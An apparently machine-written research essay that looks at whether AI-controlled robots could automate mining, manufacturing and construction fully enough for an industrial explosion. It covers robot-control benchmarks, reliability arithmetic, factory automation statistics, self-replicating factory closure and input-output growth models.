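| Simulated G1, GPT-6.2 Astra | Fitting a part on a conveyor cart: 10 of 10 | Loading laundry: 0 of 10 | Artificial Analysis |

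Much of the difficulty comes from contact. A puzzle piece has to line up with its slot, whereas a block can land anywhere in a bowl, and clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them. The conveyor result shows that precise fitting is possible, at least in simulation, where parts are clean and the physics is simplified.

A few months earlier, language models could do much less. In tests that Berman and colleagues published in July 2026, models completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when they moved a simulated arm directly. None could get a simulated G1 to stand up from the floor. The two sets of tests used different tasks and connected the model to the robot differently, so the gap between their results doesn't cleanly measure progress. The connection matters a great deal. When Berman and colleagues gave one model a cursor that showed the distance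 to any point in its view, its success rate on a set of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%.

Specialised robot models kept an advantage in some kinds of work. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on RoboColiseum, a simulated competition between four leading language models and models built for robots. The language models were better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model called Paimon at general handling, such as opening doors and pouring.

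### Reliability and speed

Suppose a robot assembles a machine in 50 steps and gets each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the product and mistakes are independent, the robot has a 0.99^50, or about 60%, chance of completing the machine correctly. If it gets each step right 96% of the time, that chance falls to about 13%.

| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Average time between failures, at one step every ten seconds |
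|---|---|---|
| 96% | 13% | 4 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 17 minutes |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2.8 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 28 hours |

The HALO results fit this arithmetic. A robot with a 91% success rate on each task would complete three in a row about 75% of the time, and the robot completed its combined tasks 70% of the time.

Robots can do better than the table implies if they detect their mistakes and try again, unless the first mistake breaks the part. A robot that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors is effectively 99.9% reliable, so it helps to have a model that checks whether each step has worked. In one RoboColiseum test, when the researchers stopped giving the model data on how far the arm had strayed from the intended movement, the success rate fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 33 minutes to 58.

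Failures also make robots slow and expensive. Playground reports that in tests with real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. At ten attempts per success, each attempt took about three minutes and $11.50. A worker who earns $30 an hour, as in Binder's example, costs $1.50 for three minutes and would usually succeed the first time.

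Playground calculates that if progress since September continued for a year, the top model would complete nine in ten of these tasks, for about $12 each. The drop in cost would come entirely from fewer failures. But the projection is based on less than three months of progress, and two models released within eight days of each other account for most of the gain. At the slower pace of the previous two years, the top model would complete about a quarter of the tasks.

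Long runs without human help would be a better test of whether robots can do factory work than success rates over short trials. The journalist Timothy B. Lee warns that the last few percentage points of reliability can take a long time. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with him and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he recalls that Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations correctly ten years earlier, but that it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%.

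### Touch and the data gap

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that today's methods can produce human dexterity. According to Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, he argues that human hands rely on a very rich sense of touch and that robots don't yet have the sensors to record anything comparable. A camera can show that fingers have closed around an egg, but not how hard they are pressing. If the training data lacks this information, more data of the same kind won't supply it.

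One reply, which Collier also reports, is that robots can use different senses from people. Driverless cars add radar and laser scanners to their cameras, and a robot hand could combine a pressure sensor with infrared. Binder adds that people can farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He also notes that robots already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

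Later results support both sides. HALO found that the robot did worse at contact-heavy tasks when the object was hidden from the camera, and named touch as something to add. GPT-6 Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece also fits Brooks's argument. On the other hand, Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leading model's odds over the next three months. Better control can therefore achieve a lot before touch becomes the limit. A useful test would be to have a person operate the same robot through its cameras. If the person succeeds where the model fails, the sensors are good enough for that task and the problem is the model.

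Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, is more concerned about how little data robots have to learn from. He estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model, and robots have nothing like that much recorded experience. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then having them collect data as they work.

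How quickly this could close the gap depends on the number of robots. Ten thousand robots recording day and night would take ten years to collect 100,000 years of experience, but a million would take only about five weeks. Many of those hours would be nearly identical, so a model would learn less from them than from the same amount of varied text. Even so, the data shortage should ease as robots spread, and sooner if early robots are useful enough to sell.

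General-purpose models weaken the objection further. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6 Astra guided robot arms without robot-specific training. So some of what a robot needs to know must be in text, code and images. The comparison with 100,000 years of reading leaves this knowledge out, because it assumes that robots have to learn everything from robot data.

### Could an AI that does every remote job run a robot?

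Binder argues that because remote work includes jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation, an AI that could do all of it would need real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. An AI with those skills, he writes, "has what it needs to operate machinery".

Part of this is true by definition. Piloting a submersible from a ship is a remote job, so an AI that can't do it can't do every remote job. The claim is more interesting if it covers only desk work. It is then a prediction that an AI good enough for all desk work will also have learned enough to control machines.

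GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for this. Its skill at spatial work on a screen seems to have carried over to robots, as Binder would expect. OpenAI presented it as a model for using computers, and one of its strengths was building 3D models of objects such as a car transmission. Within weeks, users found that it could also use a robot arm to paint and to slice cucumbers. Williams reports that it briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models from the robotics company Physical Intelligence and the Allen Institute for AI.

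But skill at desk work and skill at physical work don't always go together. Berman and colleagues found that more time to reason made little difference to how well most models handled objects, and sometimes made their handling worse. Desk work may not teach an AI how to grip a pot, for example. In RoboColiseum, a model recognised a pot but picked it up awkwardly until the researchers gave it a one-sentence instruction to hold the handles.

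Another experiment by Berman and colleagues suggests that general intelligence is most useful on unfamiliar tasks. Language models supervised MolmoAct, a specialised model that proposed each movement of a robot arm, and could accept, change or replace its proposals. On 40 familiar tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the supervisors overruled good moves. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, several supervisors had some success, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share. A factory building new kinds of machines would face many unfamiliar tasks.

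These models' failures fit the expectation that physical labour will be automated last, but they don't refute Binder, because none of the models could do every remote job.

Speed is a more practical problem. In October, Williams wrote that Astra had to pause for seconds at a time to work out its next movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thought one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement.

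Robotics engineering is largely desk work, so an AGI that could do every remote job could also build small, fast controllers to move a robot's joints, instead of moving them itself. Berman and colleagues gave language models four hours to train controllers for legged robots. The best models produced competent controllers, though none could get the humanoid off the floor. Astra has also turned recordings of a real robot into a simulation for further training. An AGI's controllers would still need testing on real robots, which would take time.

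Binder's argument is about control, but a well-controlled robot can still wear out. Cotra thinks poor control holds back today's humanoids more than poor hardware does. Lee is more worried about hands, batteries and the cost of repairs. He argues that a robot would not be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor, however good its software. In a fully automated industry, other robots would have to make those repairs.

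## How much of making a robot is already automated

Robots already help to make robots. In July 2026 the Japanese manufacturer Yaskawa began full operation of a new factory where AI-controlled robots assemble other AI-controlled robots, according to Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* (2026). But assembly is the last step, and people still do much of the work of producing the steel, gears, motors and chips.

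NASA's 1980 study gives an example of how little work self-assembly can involve. It describes a row of robots that are finished except for a single fuse each. The first robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up and does the same for the next one. In a sense each robot has reproduced, but nearly all the work went into building the row.

### Why 95% is a long way from 100%

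Closure is a production system's ability to supply everything it needs to copy itself. It can be partial, so engineers express it as a percentage. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the NASA proceedings, divides closure into matter, energy and information. A fully closed system can make and assemble all its own parts, and power and direct the work. It must also make enough of each part, fast enough.

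*Are self replicating machines feasible* points out that the system also needs the tools that make its parts. Those tools have parts of their own, which may require further tools, so the list of parts grows. The NASA team worked out that the list is finite only if each part on it requires, on average, less than one new part to make it. If the average is 0.5, the full list is twice as long as the original, and if it is 0.9, the full list is ten times as long.

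Imports can still limit the growth of a system with 95% closure, meaning one that makes 95% of its own parts by mass. Suppose a 100-ton factory takes a year to build a copy of itself but has to import 5 tons of the parts. The next year, two factories need 10 tons. By the tenth year there are 512 factories, which need 2,560 tons. If the supplier can only send 5 tons a year, the system gains one factory a year, however many it already has.

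| Closure | New factory mass per ton of imports | Imports needed in the tenth year | First year in which imports exceed 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 5,120 tons | Year 5 |
| 95% | 20 tons | 2,560 tons | Year 6 |
| 99% | 100 tons | 512 tons | Year 8 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 tons | 51 tons | Year 11 |
| 100% | No limit | None | Never |

Cutting the imported share to a tenth lets the system double a little over three more times, after which it can grow only as fast as its supplier. Labour limits growth in the same way if every new factory needs a crew.

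### What NASA's factory would have imported

NASA's seed factory would have weighed 100 tons, roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed on the Moon. Five paving robots would melt lunar soil into slabs of basalt to make a floor, while other robots mined the soil around it. The floor would hold a chemical plant, workshops for making parts, and assembly robots, all under a roof of solar cells. Setting everything up would take a year and produce a factory 120 metres across.

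The team assumed a replication time of one year, then estimated that a factory would need between 63 and 146 tons of equipment to make 100 tons of its own components in that time. A 100-ton seed was therefore consistent with the assumption, though the chapter calls its numbers "only crude estimates". If all the machines worked together on each new unit, output would pass a million tons a year after ten working years.

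The team also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to get every element it needed. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need about 3,000 tons of soil for each ton of new factory. The team's design used only 18 elements and needed 45 tons. Either factory could get more than 90% of its materials from 2 to 14 tons of soil per ton of factory. The last few percent required so much more soil that the team thought it might be cheaper to import those materials from Earth.

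Some earlier studies of manufacturing in space concluded that factories that did not have to copy themselves could achieve 90% to 96% closure. Engineers called the remaining 4% to 10% "vitamin parts". These included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light enough to ship but hard to make. Measuring closure by mass makes such a factory look more independent than it is, because a control chip may weigh only a few grams, but making one requires a chip plant.

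Nobody has measured how much human labour goes into making a robot once every supplier is included. The NASA team counted industry on Earth as closed, or self-sufficient, as long as people run it. According to the NASA chapter, the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy is unknown. Coefficient Giving still lists the sources of notable robots' components, and of the equipment that makes those components, as an open question.

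### Five million industrial robots

The best statistics cover factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), manufacturers installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The number in use rose by roughly 400,000, or 9%, to 5 million, so about a third of the new robots offset old ones that dropped out of the count. At 9% a year, the stock would double every eight years.

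China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of these. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) breaks the Chinese total down by industry. Electronics companies installed the most, at 96,400. Installations in the metal and machinery industry rose by 44% to 78,700, almost as many as carmakers installed. This figure is the most relevant to an industrial explosion, because the industry makes machine parts and production equipment.

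Robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, makes countries of different sizes comparable. South Korea has a far higher robot density than other large economies, according to the federation's figures for 2025, reported in Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*.

| Country | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | Robots installed in 2025 |
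|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,066 | 30,000 |
| Germany | 469 | Under 25,000 |
| Japan | 452 | 36,219 |
| United States | 323 | Almost 38,500 |
| China | 193 | 354,000 |
| World | 152 | Over 600,000 |

The world average is one robot for every 66 workers. Even South Korea has more than nine workers per robot. But robot density is a poor measure of how much work machines do. The federation counts only reprogrammable machines that can move parts or tools along at least three axes, which leaves out most of the equipment in a modern factory, such as conveyors and computer-controlled lathes. It also counts a welding robot that does the work of three people the same as one that runs for an hour a day.

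A country's robot density can depend as much on the number of workers as on the number of robots. The International Federation of Robotics gave China a density of 470 for 2023, ahead of Germany. The federation then adopted new employment data from China's National Bureau of Statistics, and its *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* gives a figure of 166 for 2024. The figure fell because the new data showed many more people working in China's factories, not because China had lost robots.

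The federation forecasts steady growth in the existing market, with annual installations reaching 806,000 in 2029 and no sign of a take-off. The density figures cover only manufacturing, so they exclude mines and building sites.

### From the finished robot back to the mine

A robot arm or a humanoid is mostly a set of joints. Each joint has a motor, a sensor that measures its position and usually a reducer, a compact gearbox that lowers the motor's speed to increase its turning force. Epoch AI estimates that a humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. In final assembly, workers or robots fit the joints to a frame, add the wiring and test the result. Robots are good at driving screws and lifting heavy parts, but cables are harder for them to handle because they bend.

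Machines do more of the work at the earlier stage of cutting metal parts for joints and frames. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant in Japan that machines robot components. It has 13 cells, each with four to six machine tools and the same number of robots to load and unload them. A camera finds each piece of metal, and a gripper adjusts to its size. If the camera fails to find the part, the system tries again without stopping. Motor production also has a long history of automation. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) reported on a new factory that relied mainly on robots to handle parts at the machine tools and assemble them into servo motors, the precisely controlled motors that move robot joints.

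Reducers must be made more precisely, to tolerances measured in micrometres, but they don't need the clean rooms of a chip plant. Machine tools do the cutting and grinding, while people mostly set up the machines, check the results and deal with faults.

FANUC's machining plants also make parts for the company's own machine tools, so the production chain leads back to where it started. Assembly is less automated. In the factory that makes FANUC's ROBOCUT cutting machines, workers assemble heavy parts with collaborative robots, which are designed to share a space with people. Some makers of very precise machine tools still employ craftsmen to scrape the sliding surfaces flat by hand.

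Making steel requires few people at the machines themselves. Bloomberg reported in 2017 that a new rolling mill in Donawitz, Austria, needed 14 people to make 500,000 tonnes of steel wire a year. Around 300 others, more than nine-tenths of the workforce, worked at the site in support jobs such as transport and shipping. To make the strong magnets in robot motors, machines grind an alloy to powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it and cut it to shape. There is little public evidence on how many people it takes to keep these machines running.

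Chip plants have automated most of the movement of silicon wafers between machines. In his debate with Ajeya Cotra, Timothy B. Lee guesses that most routine work in these plants is already automatic, and that people are there largely to fix the machines. He thinks their knowledge would be harder to replace than their manual work. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook. He suggests that if all of them vanished, it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the plants.

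Cotra replies that companies would have a strong reason to train AI on this knowledge, because chip plants are so valuable, and that an AI that learns quickly could also work out what is missing by reading and experimenting, though badly at first. Lee's thought experiment removes the specialists overnight, but companies that automate a plant gradually can record what its specialists do while they are still there. That makes the loss of knowledge less of a danger than Lee suggests, though it doesn't establish how long the recording would take.

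At the start of the supply chain, mining companies in Western Australia run driverless trucks and ore trains that people supervise from Perth, hundreds of kilometres away. Crews on site still repair the equipment and do much of the work around it. Jobs such as freeing a jammed crusher are much less predictable than driving a truck along a mapped private road.

### What "unmanned" factories do

FANUC's factories are the standard example of robots building robots without people. The company says its machining plants can run unmanned for "long hours, including nights and weekends". Popular accounts often go further and say the factories can run unsupervised for 30 days at a time, a figure that has circulated since the early 2000s.

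If staff work a 40-hour week and the machines run by themselves the rest of the time, the plant is unattended for 128 of the week's 168 hours, or 76%. Automation may have removed a smaller share of the labour, because the day shift can load raw metal, replace worn tools and repair whatever broke overnight. According to Design World, "lights-out" machining is commonly used for the third shift, usually the night shift. A plant that runs unattended only during that shift has no staff for about a third of the day.

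In 1980, FANUC announced a factory near Lake Yamanaka where robots would make other robots. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), the plan was for 100 supervisory staff to produce $70 million worth of equipment in the first year. Within five years, 200 people were to produce $300 million worth, with less than a tenth of the labour an ordinary machine factory would need for the same output. These figures were targets from FANUC, which wanted to sell the robots.

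In the 1970s, a study for Japan's industry ministry imagined a plant in which ten workers replaced about 750 and made some 2,000 different parts. One of its stated aims was a factory capable of "self-reproduction". The systems in use at the time were more limited. At the American company Ingersoll-Rand, six computer-controlled machine tools needed three operators and a supervisor on each 12-hour shift. By one calculation, manually operated machines would have needed 30 operators for the same output. This saving was in cutting metal, which factories have always found easier to automate than assembly.

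Freitas and Zachary expected that using robots to make robots would start a chain reaction in which cheaper robots had more uses, the extra demand paid for further automation, and robots became cheaper still. Robots have helped to make robots for more than 40 years, yet the world's stock of robots still takes eight years to double. This counts against the idea that some robot labour in robot factories is enough for a take-off. It is not much evidence about a fully closed system, because nobody has built one.

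In a more recent example, Lei Jun, founder of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, said in 2024 that the company's new phone factory in Beijing could run around the clock without production workers. A record of stoppages and maintenance visits would be better evidence of how it runs in an average week. Phones also suit automation unusually well, because a plant makes millions of nearly identical ones.

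Humanoid makers are at a much earlier stage. Agility Robotics designed its RoboFab plant in Oregon to make 10,000 humanoids a year with 500 staff. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that it was making between 150 and 500 a year, or at most 5% of the target. Agility has said its humanoids would move containers in the plant, and a rival, Figure, plans to use its own humanoids on its production line. Moving containers replaces the people who bring parts to the line rather than those who assemble the robots.

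Epoch AI also estimates, based on car and battery plants, that it would take between 40,000 and 120,000 people to run enough factories for 10 million humanoids a year. At RoboFab's planned number of staff per square foot, it would take nearly 800,000. Epoch AI expects large plants to need fewer people for their size, so the lower range is more plausible, but no humanoid maker has yet shown that it can operate with so few people.

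### Tesla's over-automated line

Tesla planned to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of 2017 on an unusually automated line. It reached that rate only in the last week of June 2018, after removing some of the machines and adding people. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote in April 2018 that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake". He said that a complex network of conveyor belts had not worked and that the company had taken it out. Tesla also set up another assembly line, with far less automation, in a large tent outside the factory.

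Tesla used a machine to place fibreglass mats on top of battery packs, but it kept failing to pick up the fluffy material. After months of trying to automate this step, Tesla tested cars with and without the mats, found no difference in noise, and dropped the part.

Robots have since become better at this kind of work. Yaskawa's new robots use three-dimensional sensors to open bags without damaging the contents. They can also retry a screw that doesn't go in properly, which has raised their success rate from 99% to more than 99.9%. If a product has 100 screws, a worker would then have to fix about one product in ten, instead of nearly two in three.

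Automating a new product while its design and production process were both changing, as Tesla tried to do, would still be a problem. A worker can adapt to a design change the same day, but Tesla's robots needed new programs and often new grippers. Robots that follow broad instructions should shorten this delay. Robots' poor results with laundry and other soft materials suggest that the hardest steps also remain difficult to automate.

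### What robots have done for output

In *Robots at Work* (2018), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that the growing use of robots alongside people added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, the output per hour of work. That is a substantial contribution from a single technology, since productivity in rich economies often grows by only 1% or 2% a year.

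Individual manufacturers gained more. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Those that adopted robots raised their output by 20% to 25% within four years compared with similar firms that did not. Their employment also rose by about 10%, so output per worker rose by 9% to 14%.

Companies that buy robots were often already doing well. Koch and his co-authors allowed for this as far as their data permitted, but they could not assign robots to firms at random. Some of the gain also came from competitors without robots, which lost sales and jobs. We therefore can't assume that every factory in a country could gain 20% in the same way.

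In both studies, robots took over some tasks and people did the rest, so successful factories hired more people. An industrial explosion requires the opposite. The results show that automation is profitable long before it is complete, which gives companies a reason to keep automating. They don't show what happens when a factory no longer needs to hire anyone, because all of the firms still needed workers.

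### Construction and repair

Building a factory is harder to automate than running one. A factory robot can do the same job in the same place for years, with a steady supply of identical parts, but on a building site the ground is uneven and the work moves as the building goes up. Excavators and cranes provide the strength, but people usually operate them. Much of the work also comes after the walls are up. Epoch AI considers the production line inside to be the more important part of making a factory, where workers install precision equipment, check that it performs properly and develop the process.

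Epoch AI estimates that building the factories for 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000 people. If robots took over every job inside the finished factories but none on the building sites, between a quarter and a half of this workforce would remain. The calculation leaves out the people who build mines, power stations and component plants.

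Repair poses a different problem because the right response depends on the fault. FANUC's machining cells recover by themselves when a camera misses a part, because the right response is always to look again. But a broken spindle requires someone to find the fault, reach it, remove the damaged part and fit a new one, perhaps on a machine that wasn't designed for a robot to take apart. Faults are also varied and fairly rare, so a robot would have few examples of each kind to learn from. The need for repairs grows with the total number of machines, and it continues even if the factory stops expanding.

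No statistics rank these jobs by how close they are to full automation. The case that construction and repair lag behind assembly is fairly strong, based on staffing figures and how irregular the work is. Chip plants are harder to place because they have automated more of their routine work than most factories, but may depend the most on a few people with rare knowledge.

Lee adds that much of this work is scattered. People climb telephone poles and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect cables. If robots can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be in Chile for the other 1%. He thinks an AI-run civilisation whose machines fall short in this way would need tens of millions of people to keep it going. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough, working alongside millions of robots. She expects general-purpose robots to learn many of the leftover tasks at once, as language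 models learned to write essays and code from the same broad training, so engineers wouldn't have to automate each one separately.

They disagree just as widely about when full closure could happen, meaning that AI and its machines could maintain themselves and grow without any human labour. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, and his median estimate is fifty years. He bases this partly on the small delivery robots he saw working well on a university campus six years before the interview. The company behind them has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still far from being everywhere.

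## How fast an automated economy could copy itself

If machines could do every job in mining, manufacturing and construction, the speed of growth would depend mainly on how long industry takes to produce equipment worth as much as what it already has. Researchers have estimated this from a few national totals and from detailed records of what hundreds of industries buy from each other. Both approaches suggest output could double in about a year.

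### Two quick estimates

In 2022 American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produced about $2.6 trillion of value added, according to Forethought. Value added is the value of an industry's output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys from others. Dividing the capital by the yearly value added gives a payback time of about two years. (Forethought's note prints the totals in billions and inverts the division, but the result is right.) The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts value added slightly higher, at $2.68 trillion, which makes the payback time almost exactly two years.

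Part of that value added paid the workers, and an automated industry would have to pay for robots instead. Forethought puts labour at very roughly half of the cost. Manufacturers spent $1.25 trillion on pay and benefits in 2022, or 47% of value added, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees*. If robots cost as much as people, the payback time would rise to 3.8 years. Forethought expects them to cost less, and expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh their cost. It allows only a little time for construction, because companies in a hurry have built very large factories in under a year.

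The largest adjustment is for better management, and it is also the step with the least evidence. Forethought guesses that highly capable AI, directing every machine and robot, could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. That would shorten it from two years to six to twelve months, which is how Forethought reaches its conclusion of "roughly 1 year or less".

Manufacturers can't copy themselves without builders, and construction needs little capital for its output. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reprints official data, values the construction industry's capital at $458 billion in 2022. The industry's value added that year was $1.11 trillion, so its capital pays back in five months. Manufacturing and construction together pay back in about a year and a half. Including power stations would lengthen the average, because they need much more capital per dollar of output.

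Forethought also estimated how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours, and Forethought assumes that with good direction it would get twice as much done per hour. It would then do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

This is too fast for a whole economy, which would have to double its factories as well. If a company spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, it charges a tenth of that cost to each year's robots. An economy that doubles its robots in one year has to build a second set of factories in that year, so the factory cost per robot is ten times higher. If doubling takes two years, the cost is five times higher. In two years a robot does $480,000 worth of work, which would almost cover a fivefold increase in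 factory cost even if that cost made up the robot's whole price.

Building faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling in five months would require building new ones within weeks. Forethought thinks both problems become manageable at a doubling time of about two years, and raises its estimate to between one and two years. It then accounts for cheaper production. If half the cost of making a robot is human mental work that AI could do almost for free, the doubling time halves to about a year or less.

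Forethought gives this second method less weight and has low confidence in a precise figure. Its note puts the first doublings "on the order of a year" in one place and at a few years in another. As a precedent, it mentions that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. But those industries could draw workers, steel and machine tools from an economy many times their size, which an economy doubling everything at once could not do.

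### Why capital doubles before it has paid for itself

Forethought treats the payback time as the doubling time. With steady reinvestment, the economy doubles sooner than that, because new equipment can start work before the rest of the copy is finished.

Suppose an industry has 24 machines and a payback time of two years, so it makes one machine a month. If it stores the new machines, it will have 24 of them after 24 months. If it puts each one to work at once, it will have 25 machines making machines in the second month and slightly more than 26 in the third. The stock then grows by one twenty-fourth each month and doubles in 17 months.

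With continuous reinvestment, the growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so the economy doubles in 0.69 times the payback time. That is 1.4 years for a two-year payback and three and a half months for a five-month payback.

Wear slows growth. If 9% of the capital wears out each year, an industry with a two-year payback grows at 41% a year instead of 50%, and doubles in 20 months.

### An economy with two industries

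A single payback time doesn't show how industries depend on each other. More workshops are useless without more steel, and steelworks need machines from the workshops. The following example uses invented numbers and includes only these two industries, with free robot labour.

A machine contains 10 tons of steel. One machine in a steelworks makes 30 tons of steel a year, and two machines in a workshop build three new machines a year.

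Suppose the economy has 300 machines. Of these, 100 work in steelworks and make 3,000 tons of steel a year. The other 200 use all of that steel to build 300 new machines a year. The growth rate is therefore 100% a year, and the economy doubles in a little over eight months.

The economy grows more slowly with any other split. With 150 machines in each industry, the workshops build only 225 machines a year and half the steel is left over. With 50 in steelworks and 250 in workshops, there is only enough steel for 150 new machines, although the workshops could build 375. Growth is fastest if a third of the machines stay in steelworks as the economy grows, so that both industries expand at the same rate, which economists call balanced growth. The fastest balanced rate, when the economy reinvests everything, is the von Neumann growth rate, named after John von Neumann, whose model of an expanding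 economy appeared in English in 1945.

If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, 30 of the 300 new machines replace old ones and growth falls to 90%. The table lists everything needed to calculate this.

| Requirement | For 1 ton of steel a year | For 1 new machine a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | None | 10 tons |
| Machines installed | 1/30 | 2/3 |
| Machines replaced each year | 1/300 | 1/15 |

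### The general equation

The same calculation works for any number of industries. Let x be a list of their yearly outputs. Production uses up some of each good, some replaces worn-out capital, some becomes new capital, and people consume the rest:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

- **A** is a table of materials. Its entry for row i and column j is the amount of good i that industry j uses up per unit of output.
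- **D** is a table of replacements. Each entry is the amount of good i that industry j needs every year to replace worn-out capital, per unit of output.
- **B** is a table of capital. Each entry is the stock of good i that industry j must have installed to make one unit of output a year.
- **dx/dt** is the rate at which yearly outputs rise, so B(dx/dt) is the new capital required for expansion.
- **c** is consumption.

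For the fastest growth, set c to zero. In balanced growth, every output rises at the same rate g, so dx/dt = gx. If v is the fixed mix of outputs, the equation becomes:

(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves v unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after production has used up its materials and replaced its worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g.

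In the example, let s be the output of steel and m the output of machines. The steel row of the equation is s − 10m = 0, because all the steel goes into machines. The machine row is m − s/300 − m/15 = g(s/30 + 2m/3). Substituting s = 10m gives 0.9m = gm, so g is 0.9, or 90% a year.

For hundreds of industries, a computer solves the equation as an eigenvalue problem. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A − D) gives:

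(I − A − D)⁻¹Bv = (1/g)v

An equation of this size has many solutions, but an economy can't produce a negative amount of anything. The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices without negative entries, guarantees that the solution with the largest 1/g has no negative outputs. Its g is the fastest rate at which the industries can keep growing together.

### American industry in 398 parts

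In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solved this equation for the United States. The figures for materials come from the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He used 398 industries and data for 2017, the latest year with tables this detailed. The figures for capital come from official accounts that divide each industry's buildings and equipment into about 60 types. He added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, since private industry couldn't run without them.

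The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. But that economy changed far less than an automated one would. In the mix of output that grows fastest, machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, construction from 4.7% to 19.5% and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Consumer goods that no industry needs as inputs drop out.

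The answer also depends on utilisation, the share of the week in which equipment is running. If a machine runs twice as long, each unit of output needs half as much capital, though a car still contains the same amount of steel. Binder considers four levels:

- **Current** is how much plants produce now.
- **Full production** means running at full capacity within existing shifts.
- **Emergency** means staffing every plant around the clock, as in a war, with normal stops for maintenance and tool changes.
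- **168 hours a week** means never stopping at all.

He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and hot equipment would still have to cool. The gap between these two levels is wide because some industries leave their equipment idle for most of the week. The construction industry's equipment works about 40 hours a week in the model's data, so running it for all 168 hours would more than quadruple its output.

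The calculation assumes a machine lasts the same number of years however hard it works, which adds some uncertainty at high utilisation. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 2.5 percentage points lower at emergency utilisation and 9 points lower at 168 hours a week. These corrections are small compared with the free-labour growth rates of 85% and 138%.

### Paying for the robots

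In an automated economy, the cost of labour is the cost of building and running the machines that do it. Binder therefore added two more industries to the model, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres.

His central estimate is that a $30,000 robot body, working almost non-stop, does the work of four full-time employees who would each cost $70,000 a year. The robot body's price is therefore about 10 cents for each dollar of physical labour it replaces in a year. Because no robot industry of this kind exists at scale, he assumes that robot makers buy roughly the same inputs as makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, and that their factories resemble car factories.

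Every automated worker, at a desk or in a mine, also needs computing power. Binder uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations a second may be enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. It can also run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works about 2,000, so one server could replace about 130 people. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about 5 cents for each dollar of labour it could replace in a year.

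This cost is very uncertain because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. But AGI is defined as AI that can do the work at a competitive cost, which limits how high the cost can go. At the model's rental price, a server costs $140,000 a year, or about $1,100 for each worker it replaces. If AI needed more than about 65 times as much computing power, it would cost more than the $70,000 worker and would not meet the definition.

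At the central estimates, paying for robots and computers reduces growth at emergency utilisation from 0.85 to 0.79 a year. Robot making accounts for only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the expansion is ordinary equipment for the robots to operate.

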